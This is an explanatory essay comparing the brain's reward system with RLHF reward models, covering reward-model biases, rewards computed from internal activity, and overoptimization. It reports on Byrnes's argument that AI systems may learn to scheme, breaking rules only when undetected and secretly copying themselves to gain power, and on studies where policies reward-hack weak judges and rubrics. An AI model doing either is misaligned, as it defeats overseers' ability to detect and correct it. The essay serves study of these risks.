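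Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The Gemma-based one put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the Llama-based one put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The lowest-ranked entries were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama-based model. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words appeared disproportionately in answers that raters had rejected as unsafe.

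Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Part of the reason is that positive words are more common in English, but even when the researchers controlled for how positive a word was, the effect remained in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt and in eight when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Word frequency matters a great deal for predicting text but should matter very little for judging an answer, so this effect looks like a leftover from pretraining.

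The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking of more than 7,000 items from the website EloEverything. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia.

| Item | Users' rank | Average rank across the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
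| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The average rank correlation between a reward model and the users was 0.29, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, a reward model and the users would put a random pair of items in the same order about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Two reward models would agree on about 78 percent of pairs.

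The reward models therefore had more in common with one another than with these people. Shared pretraining text could explain this, but so could shared preference data, since several of the models came from the same developers. The users also weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures. Christian and colleagues suggest that some of the differences reflect what a model misses when it learns about value from language alone. For example, inborn circuits make air extremely valuable to anyone who runs short of it, but people probably don't write about this often.

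### Values that preference data doesn't remove

The 2025 study gave only weak evidence that a reward model's leanings come from its base model. The ten reward models differed in many ways, and once the researchers accounted for leaderboard rank, the base model explained little of the pattern of agreement among them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a 2026 follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues, tested the idea more directly.

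The study used a word list that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (words such as "success" and "skills") and *communion* (words such as "friends" and "relationships"). It gave the same ten reward models 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones.

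The language models that the reward models were built on had the same leanings, even right after pretraining. The researchers compared two of them using the formula behind DPO to calculate the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama one. They weighted each token by its average probability under the two models, because otherwise tokens that neither model would write could get extreme scores. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that they checked, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

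Next, the researchers trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap largely went away. But models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because that group's method was designed to preserve the networks' ability to generate text.

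An inherited leaning can affect the policy twice, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its original leaning and the reward model can push it further the same way. Suppose a starting model is three times as likely to write "freedom" as "love", and people have no preference between them. A reward model that matched people's preferences would give the words equal scores, so the ratio would stay at 3. If the reward model instead shares the policy's leaning and scores "freedom" 0.5 higher, the ideal policy with $\beta$ at 1 multiplies the ratio by $e^{0.5}$, to about 4.9.

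The experiments show that a reward model's scores depend on its base model as well as on the people whose preferences it is supposed to represent. They don't establish that reward models overlook serious mistakes by policies from the same family. Preferring freedom to love isn't a moral failing, and one-word answers are very different from advice to a grieving person.

The steering subsystem doesn't get its standards from the learner's training data, so it avoids this problem. But it relies on the learner for facts. If you wrongly believe that a friend is fine, your Thought Assessors won't forecast her distress, so your inborn circuits won't respond to it.

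### Rewarding a thought

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on the learner's visible actions and the state of the world. He took the name from behaviorism, the school of psychology that studied outward behavior rather than thoughts and feelings. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what is happening inside the learner.

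A game score, a unit test and InstructGPT's reward model all provide behaviorist rewards. Non-behaviorist rewards are rare in AI, though some systems get a reward for curiosity, which depends on how new something is to the learner. Byrnes believes the human drives behind sociality and morality are also non-behaviorist.

Suppose a woman tells a nervous colleague that his talk went well. She might be thinking about his relief or about a favor she plans to ask him. A behaviorist reward would be the same in both cases, because she says the same words and he reacts the same way. In Byrnes's model, the thought of his relief can produce a reward by itself, so her brain can reinforce one motive more than the other even if nobody else learns which one she had.

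### "Do not get caught"

The distinction matters to Byrnes because a behaviorist penalty for lying in practice penalizes getting caught lying. Suppose a system has 100 opportunities to break a rule, and its supervisor would detect the violation in 90 of them. The system gains 1 point for each undetected violation and loses 5 for each detected one.

| What the system does | Undetected cases | Detected cases | Total |
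|---|---|---|---|
| Never breaks the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always breaks the rule | +10 | −450 | −440 |
| Breaks it only when undetected | +10 | 0 | +10 |

The supervisor meant to reward obedience, but the last strategy earns the most. Better detection reduces its advantage, but only perfect detection would remove it.

Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable learner to end up with something like the last strategy. He predicts *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to be cooperative while looking for chances to do something very harmful. His main example is an AI that would secretly copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power if it were confident of getting away with it. He makes this argument about brain-like AGI and about future language models that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning. He claims only that the AI would take a safe opportunity if it had one, not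 that it will ever get one.

Developers might respond by setting traps called *honeypots*, which give a system an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved and penalize it if it does. Byrnes recommends honeypots for testing but doubts that they would change a system's goals. He compares the system to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape. If a riot later leaves the gates open, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments only taught him which attempts fail.

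The prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, though, so the argument also needs an explanation of why a system would want to break rules at all. Byrnes answers that small violations will sometimes go unnoticed in training and earn a reward, and that the system will generalize from them. In his analogy, a child who gets a thrill from climbing trees may come to want to go to outer space. This is plausible, but children's ambitions are weak evidence about how far an artificial learner would generalize from minor violations.

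A simpler rule might also be easier to learn, and "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody can tell". Byrnes doesn't think this would help much, since reinforcement learners already learn exceptions when those exceptions increase reward. For example, a game-playing system can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

A more promising idea is to strengthen the supervisor along with the learner. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the system in training. Byrnes replied that AI assistants would still miss some violations. A reader objected that the assistants need only be good enough that the learner can't systematically exploit them. The numbers in the table support this objection. The last strategy works only if the system can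 tell which violations will go undetected. With a penalty of 5, breaking the rule yields a net gain only when the chance of escaping detection is above five in six, and with a penalty of 50, above 98 percent. After the exchange, Byrnes revised this part of his post and granted that such assistants might keep a comparably powerful system from drifting very far toward scheming.

The same reader pointed out that rewards usually depend on what a system did over a limited period. Secretly gathering power would be rewarded only if it produced results within that period, so the reader thought Byrnes should say that scheming might happen, not that it is inevitable. Byrnes answered that people plan much further ahead than any reward they have experienced, and said that his ten-year-old has a 30-year career plan. That may be a fair prediction for brain-like AGI, but each InstructGPT episode ended after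 a single answer.

Byrnes accepts that ordinary RLHF hasn't produced this sort of scheming. He thinks this is partly because the episodes are so short and partly because RLHF isn't a strong source of new abilities. He is more worried about training on verifiable rewards, because models trained that way have often lied and cheated.

Another reader asked whether the argument would apply equally to an imperfect non-behaviorist reward, since a system could learn to follow the rules unless it can fake the internal signs of sincerity that the reward depends on. Byrnes partly agreed, and he acknowledges in his post that he doesn't explain exactly how the pessimistic argument fails for the non-behaviorist rewards in human brains. This is a large gap, because the table shows why a behaviorist reward can favor selective rule-breaking but gives no reason to think that access to thoughts would solve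 the problem.

### Rewards computed from internal activity

Researchers have begun to base rewards on what happens inside a language model. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire tried to reduce *hallucinations*, false claims that a model presents as fact. They used *probes*, small classifiers that predict one property of a text from a larger network's internal activity while it processes that text.

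The experiment started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model, and about 20,000 questions designed to produce long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labeled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated. The probes learned to predict these labels from the internal activity of a frozen copy of Gemma.

During reinforcement learning, whenever a probe flagged a claim, the policy had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was the product of these scores and the original Gemma's ratings of legibility and relevance. Each score cost about one ninetieth as much as one from Gemini with web search.

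The final system hallucinated 58 percent less than the original model, as long as the probes kept running alongside it and it could choose the best of 32 attempted corrections. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims by default. Another 13 came from successful corrections, and 35 from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which improved the rest of the answer.

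This is good evidence that internal activity can provide a reward for something as hard to check as factual accuracy, using little compute. But the probes scored the frozen copy's activity as it processed the policy's correction, not the policy's own activity. Two policies that wrote identical corrections for different reasons would get the same reward, so the reward is still behaviorist by Byrnes's definition. It also works much like an ordinary reward model, which computes a score from a language model's internal activity.

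Goodfire's *intentional design* compares current training to open-loop control, in which engineers train a model, evaluate it and then adjust the setup for the next attempt. Goodfire believes it could develop closed-loop control, which would let engineers steer a model during training.

### Letting the reward depend on the learner's own thoughts

Byrnes defends research on rewards that depend on the learner's internal activity. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that the human brain already has such rewards. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. He infers that the reward must respond to activity in the learned world model.

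The usual concern is that rewarding a model according to what a probe detects will teach the model to conceal things from the probe. Byrnes agrees that this makes the straightforward version almost certainly a bad idea for language models. He thinks the brain avoids the most direct form of the problem because it stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. In his simplified picture, a thought activates a set of concepts, and its desirability is a weighted sum of them:

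$$v = \sum_i w_i b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is how active concept $i$ is, and $w_i$ is how good or bad the brain has learned to consider it. Rewards change the weights $w_i$, while prediction errors change the concepts. If someone feels terrible after deceiving a friend, the weight on deception falls, but the concept of deception stays accurate because the person still needs it to understand other people. A language model has no such division, so a reward can change the same internal activity that a probe is supposed to read.

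Byrnes concedes in a February 2026 footnote that the separation is only partial. The reward won't directly create a plan that escapes detection, but if one comes up by chance, the reward will make it more frequent. He thinks the approach is worth studying but accepts that it may not work at all.

One reader doubted that the brain has such a system for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states, though it might have one for tracking the positions of objects. This objection is hard to dismiss until someone finds the circuits. Another reader suggested applying these rewards only to the parts of a language model that hold desires, but admitted that such parts may not exist.

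According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI, by contrast, advises against showing automated graders even the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out in words, so that the model doesn't learn to evade the separate systems that monitor it. This advice is part of *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's initial guidelines, released in September 2026, for the safety evidence that developers should have before they continue reinforcement learning on the most advanced models.

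Nobody was reading people's thoughts to check whether they were safe, so there was no evolutionary pressure to keep those thoughts from affecting reward. Developers do want to read a model's reasoning, and that reasoning is more trustworthy as evidence if it has never affected the reward. So a reward model that could favor the thought behind a kind answer, as Byrnes believes the brain does, might make it harder for developers to tell whether the kindness was genuine.

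## Supervision for life and supervision only during training

The steering subsystem evaluates thoughts throughout a person's life, whereas InstructGPT's reward model evaluated outputs only during training, before customers used the final policy. An experiment on rats suggests that a lifelong supervisor can do something that a supervisor present only during training can't. This matters because, according to Premise 3, the signal shapes both learners in the same way.

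### A lever that predicts salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers came out of the walls. One lever appeared with a sound, and then a tube delivered water three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats gaped in disgust. Another lever predicted sugar water, and a control lever predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

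The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe sodium shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out again, this time with no salt water. The rats went to it the first time it appeared and were sniffing and nibbling it within seconds, although the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them. They responded to the sugar lever as before and still ignored the control lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more interested in levers in general. Once the rats had recovered from the shortage, they lost much of their interest in the salt lever, again before they had retasted the salt water.

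Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts a slower change, because the lever's value is a stored forecast that changes only when events correct it. Suppose the stored value is −4, the salt would now be worth +8, and each tasting closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The forecast would turn positive only after the fourth tasting, but the rats' behavior changed before the first.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed an equation that allows such a jump. As Robinson and Berridge apply it, the cue's current pull combines what the animal has learned with a factor $\kappa$ for the present state of its body:

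$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the remembered reward. If the body is in the same state as during training, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. If the remembered reward is −2 and the sodium shortage raises $\kappa$ to 20, the part in brackets becomes about +1. Multiplying −2 by a positive number could never make it positive. The factor $\kappa$ would also have to be specific to salt, because the rats' interest in the sugar lever didn't rise. The equation describes the reversal, but it doesn't show where the brain stores the rule that a body short of sodium needs salt.

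Byrnes places the rule for valuing salt in the steering subsystem. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he points out that salt deficiency can be fatal, so an animal shouldn't have to discover the remedy by trial and error. On his reading, the lever makes a Thought Assessor produce the same forecast of salt whether or not the rat is short of sodium. The inborn circuits respond to that forecast with negative valence in a healthy rat and positive valence in a depleted one. Because they combine the old forecast with new information about the body, the valence can change without the forecast changing.

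The behavior fits this account well, but the experiment doesn't establish the location. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. Fos increased most in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, when the lever and the salt shortage occurred together. The shortage alone also raised the average in the lateral hypothalamus, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Byrnes himself offers a rival explanation. The rats may have occasionally been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty feed, and their valence assessor may have generalized from those meals. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking.

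### Hunger, thirst and distance

The reward changes along with the cue. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neuron activity in rats normally falls below baseline when the animals taste salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than the researchers had seen for sugar. They know of no other food that can switch between punishment and reward like this, so salt may be an extreme case.

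Hunger usually changes the size of the reward. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, by Kent Berridge, describes a general pattern called *alliesthesia*, in which food is more pleasant to a hungry animal and warmth to a cold one. The hypothalamus contains AgRP neurons, which become more active when the body is short of food. Activating them artificially makes a well-fed mouse eat.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* builds this dependence into a reinforcement learner through a *drive function*, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state. In a simple version, the reward is how much an action reduces that distance. Suppose the ideal level of some nutrient is 100. A meal that adds 10 gives a reward of 10 if the level is 70, but a reward of −10 if it is already 100.

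In this example, the rule stays fixed and only its input from the body changes. A reward model's scores can also depend on circumstances, since the same answer can score differently after different prompts. The two differ in that the steering subsystem is still running when the circumstances change.

Hunger is weaker evidence for instant revaluation than salt, because every adult rat has eaten while hungry and could have learned how good that is. Thirst can even be evidence against it. Byrnes discusses an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. Rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly favored the lever. Rats without that experience pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

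Byrnes suspects that the delay explains much of the difference. Salt water arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that forecasts of bodily reactions fade within seconds of delay or distraction, while forecasts of valence extend much further ahead. His human example is Dickinson, who ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily and was sick that night from too much wine. The next morning Dickinson set off to find more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he saw it on the stalls. In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, because some bodily forecasts in people seem to extend further.

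If this is roughly right, inborn circuits can correct a person most quickly when the consequences are close and vivid. A friend's tears might stop an unkind remark halfway through. Whether someone rejects a plan that will hurt another person in six months depends more on the valence that past experience has attached to it. These circuits can also fail to correct habits. After enough repetition, a rat will keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, apparently because the action has acquired a value of its own.

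### After the reward model has gone

Once an ordinary language model is in use, no reward model scores its answers and its weights no longer change. It relies entirely on the disposition it acquired in training, a tendency to write certain things in certain contexts. This disposition can be very sensitive to context, so the same model may comfort a panicking speaker and answer a tax question with a table.

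But all of this sensitivity has to come from training. The policy resembles the rats that had learned what sugar water does for thirst, though its training covered far more situations than a rat's life does. It has no counterpart to a circuit that was ready for sodium shortage before the animal ever experienced one. If developers find after release that their reward model scored cheerful advice to bereaved people too highly, they can fix the reward model in an afternoon, but the released policy will keep giving that advice until they retrain it. Premise 3 is therefore false about timing for a model that runs without its reward model.

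Some systems keep the scorer. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the winner. The earlier example had three possible answers, with rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. Without any reinforcement learning, the user would see them this often:

| Answers drafted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
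| 4 | 13% | 83% | 4% |
| 64 | almost 0% | 53% | 47% |

Suppose the developers now substitute a reward model that scores A highest. With four drafts, the user would immediately see A about 97 percent of the time, although the policy hadn't changed. This is the closest a language model comes to the salt experiment. It also resembles Byrnes's picture of valence, in which a poor thought fades and another replaces it. But the policy doesn't learn from the selection, so it will keep writing the same kinds of drafts, and the reward model can't choose an answer that none of them contains.

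In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, the probes that scored the model during training kept running afterward, and most of the drop in false claims came from corrections made with them running. That part of the drop would probably have disappeared if Goodfire had released the policy without the probes.

Developers can also resume supervision between releases by collecting users' ratings, fitting a new reward model and training the next version against it. This corrects mistakes that nobody anticipated, but only in the next version of the model, not in the conversation where they occurred. The gap between versions can be short. In 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor described retraining its autocomplete model on users' behavior and releasing new versions several times a day. The training rewarded suggestions that users accepted and penalized those they rejected.

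A commenter on Byrnes's work pointed out that memories appear to move gradually from the hippocampus to the cortex, perhaps mostly during sleep, so people, like language models, may do some of their learning in rounds. That would narrow the difference in how quickly the two systems learn, but it wouldn't affect the comparison with the salt experiment, where the rats' behavior changed before they had any new taste to learn from.

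*Continual learning*, in which a model's weights keep changing during use, restores lifelong supervision only if a reward continues to guide the changes. In 2025, researchers at MIT built a system called SEAL that writes its own study notes about a new document and then trains on them. During its development, reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers afterward. After that stage, the system could keep updating itself from new documents without any reward. It would learn more about the world, but nothing would re-evaluate how it uses that knowledge. Cursor's autocomplete model is closer to the brain because it continues to learn from a reward during use, though that reward measures only whether programmers accept its suggestions.

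### Whether values last without a supervisor

A disposition that persists after supervision ends might be enough for kindness. Byrnes and Belrose touched on this kind of persistence in their 2023 exchange, though their example was an AI secretly planning murder. Pope and Belrose had argued that training would detect the circuitry behind such a plan and put it to better use. Byrnes replied that a person can have a secret desire for years and never act on it, through millions of other thoughts, without the brain necessarily overwriting it. He guessed that this is because the brain edits desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which he considers much cruder than the gradient descent that trains neural networks.

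Belrose found the example confusing. She asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how Byrnes knew that it wasn't doing so. She wrote that a desire has many causes, including the reward circuitry.

Her objection limits what the example can show about life without a supervisor. The steering subsystem is present throughout those years, and the desire may persist because the person enjoys thinking about it. The example is still evidence against the idea that further learning always removes desires that serve no purpose. In Byrnes's model, rewards adjust the values of whatever concepts are active at the time, so a desire that rarely comes to mind would get few corrections. This would preserve a rarely used kindness as well as an old grudge. Nothing overwrites either kind of desire in a language model in ordinary use, because the gradient descent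 that Pope and Belrose rely on has stopped.

Byrnes returns to the problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), which is about brain-like AGI. He presents an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks that pride in being good can guide someone for a while, but that in the long term it needs support from real experiences, such as winning approval or getting caught. People do start to behave badly or erratically when they lack social contact or have unchecked power over others.

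The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee didn't have absolute power, as the optimist admits, and he had plenty of social contact. Both sides rely on anecdotes. The optimist also suggests that any need people have for occasional anchoring might come from a parameter that an engineer could set differently.

Byrnes also examines his own honesty. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which seems to support the pessimist. But he worries about this even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and he is hardly bothered by annoying people in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his self-image as honest and correct. He thinks such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only in certain setups. His introspection makes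 this plausible, but it can't show how long the motive would last without other people, because he has never lived without them.

The pessimist's deeper reason is a dilemma about whether a system should keep updating on the signals that mark things as good or bad. If it does, new technology will eventually create situations where the signals no longer match what their designers meant. If it stops, it will still learn about the world, and its old values will gradually lose their meaning as its concepts change. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but leans toward continuing the updates, mainly because people already live that way. He also warns that stopping them doesn't by itself make a system nice, and tends to produce things like phobias, which persist because nothing corrects them.

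An ordinary language model stops receiving updates after training, but it largely avoids the problem Byrnes associates with stopping them. Its concepts and values freeze at the same time, so they can't diverge in the weights, although a long conversation can still lead it into situations that its training never covered. A system like SEAL would lose this protection if it kept learning for years after its last reward. It might still be disposed to help people while its understanding of what helps them changed, with no supervisor to notice.

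## Whether the learner can exploit its supervisor

Permanent supervision helps only while the supervisor's scores remain accurate. Premise 4 is that a training signal keeps working as the learner grows more capable. In both systems, a small supervisor trains a larger learner, which might find ways to raise the score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

### A reward model in place of people

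Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimizing against a reward model goes wrong. Having people judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers substituted a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

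At first both scores rose. Then the gold score fell while the proxy's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold score followed one formula under reinforcement learning and another under best-of-n sampling:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The number $a$ sets the early gain, and $b$ sets how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

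Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4 under reinforcement learning. The starting policy scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | about 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The peak is where the slope is zero, at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, or about 4.5. For any values of $a$ and $b$, the policy loses all its gains by about 2.7 times that distance, which here is 12.2. By 15 it is worse than before training. The proxy's score grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so someone who watched only that score would think the last policy was the best.

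Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. If $b$ were 0.35 instead of 0.4, the peak would move to a distance of 6.4 and rise to 2.24. A better supervisor therefore allows more training before the decline starts.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equal in variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy's score and would never fall. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy learns to always score longer answers higher. The policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores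 to answers containing apologies. A policy trained on those scores could apologize more and more without becoming more considerate.

One result seems to support premise 4. When Gao and colleagues used a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, it didn't exploit the proxy any more than the smaller one did. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. But they tried only two policy sizes, and they warned that neither was powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They advised caution about applying their curves to systems that could.

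They also estimated what would happen if developers stopped $k$ times during training to collect fresh comparisons and fit a new reward model. Under simple assumptions, this adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final score. In the example above, four rounds would add about 2.5 at the original peak, which more than doubles the gain. The brain corrects its Thought Assessors throughout the day, so they should be hard to exploit for long, but the inborn circuits that correct them get no such updates.

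### How much a supervisor's knowledge limits the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the best achievable gain depends on $M$, the number of comparisons, and $K$, the allowed KL divergence. Their answer, leaving out constants, was

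$$\text{gain} \approx \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The formula comes from a selection problem. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best answer in a sample improves only slowly as the sample grows. A learner can't reliably pick out a better answer than the comparisons allow it to recognize, however far it moves from its starting point. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the square root of $\log M$ from 2.5 to 3.6, and so raises this limit by about 40 percent.

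The formula fitted their results well, though a plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well for the smallest proxies. They used best-of-n sampling and mathematical reweighting rather than training a policy. If the result also holds for training, a more capable learner will reach the limit of its supervisor's knowledge sooner, and developers will need far more comparisons to raise that limit.

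Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score.

But an imperfect supervisor doesn't always produce a rise and fall. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score gets every score wrong but ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's accuracy matters most among the best answers. A reward model that can't distinguish bad advice from terrible advice may cause little trouble, because a trained policy rarely writes either. It does need to distinguish a kind answer from one that only looks kind, which is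 much harder.

### Weak judges and strong learners

A supervisor can train a learner to outperform the supervisor. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the validation problems itself. The policy began slightly below that and peaked at 72.6 percent.

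After the peak, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Getting a high reward through a flaw in the scoring is called *reward hacking*. Reward hacking happened faster with an even weaker judge.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the same policy as a critic that argues against each solution. The critic receives more reward when the judge rejects the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, and adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between that and training without it. In early trials without a word limit, though, the critic also exploited the judge, winning almost every time by writing at length.

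These results suggest that the trouble comes from the gap in ability between judge and policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this against the alternative that the judge's own quality matters more. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters and trained on grade-school mathematics. These are the results for the smaller policy under three judges from the same family, on problems it hadn't trained on:

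| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepted, start → step 150 | Correct answers, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Judges that were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up accepting more wrong answers. In a comparison that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the bigger lead over its policy was exploited 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the size of the lead determined the pace. But Wang had only 12 pairings of policy and judge, too few to separate the effect of a judge's initial accuracy from the effect of its lead. Only one of the judges was smaller than its policy, so the experiment can't show what happens when the learner is far ahead.

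Even the best judge, which had 7 billion parameters, made simple mistakes. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it. Adding three numbers takes far less ability than solving the problem, so a small program could have supervised this step perfectly, but no such program exists for supervising kindness.

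### When the instructions are incomplete

Rubrics break a judgment into smaller questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies against one grader and had three leading models from different families check the results. They found two problems. Sometimes the grader gave credit for a criterion the answer didn't meet, and sometimes it applied the rubric correctly but the rubric left out something important.

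*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such graders, reports that when a model was trained on medical rubrics with a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that its answers didn't meet rose from 39 to 65 percent. There was no such trend with a strong grader, but judges who saw no rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts.

An answer to the panicking speaker could meet every item on the earlier rubric and also mention that most audiences notice nerves. Even a perfect grader would give it full marks. *CARE* (2026) recommends rewriting a criterion that has a loophole and adding a new one when the rubric has missed something. Both repairs require someone to notice the bad answers first.

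Policies don't find every flaw. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies exploited six of the eight biases researchers planted in a grader, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the usual exploits. All three are common in human writing, so a pretrained policy will produce them early and often enough for the reward to strengthen them.

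More capable models can also rely less on cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) compared programming agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all of the agents did well on the visible tests. Scores dropped less on the hidden tests for stronger models, apparently because they were better at working out what the tests were for, but even the strongest did somewhat worse. The benchmark compares different models doing tasks, so it doesn't show how a strong model would change if it kept training against the visible tests.

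### Sweeteners, posters and pills

People exploit their own steering subsystems too. An artificial sweetener sets off the tongue's sugar detectors but provides almost no energy. A poster of a pop star can activate circuits that evolved to respond to real people, and some drugs act directly on the brain's reward signals.

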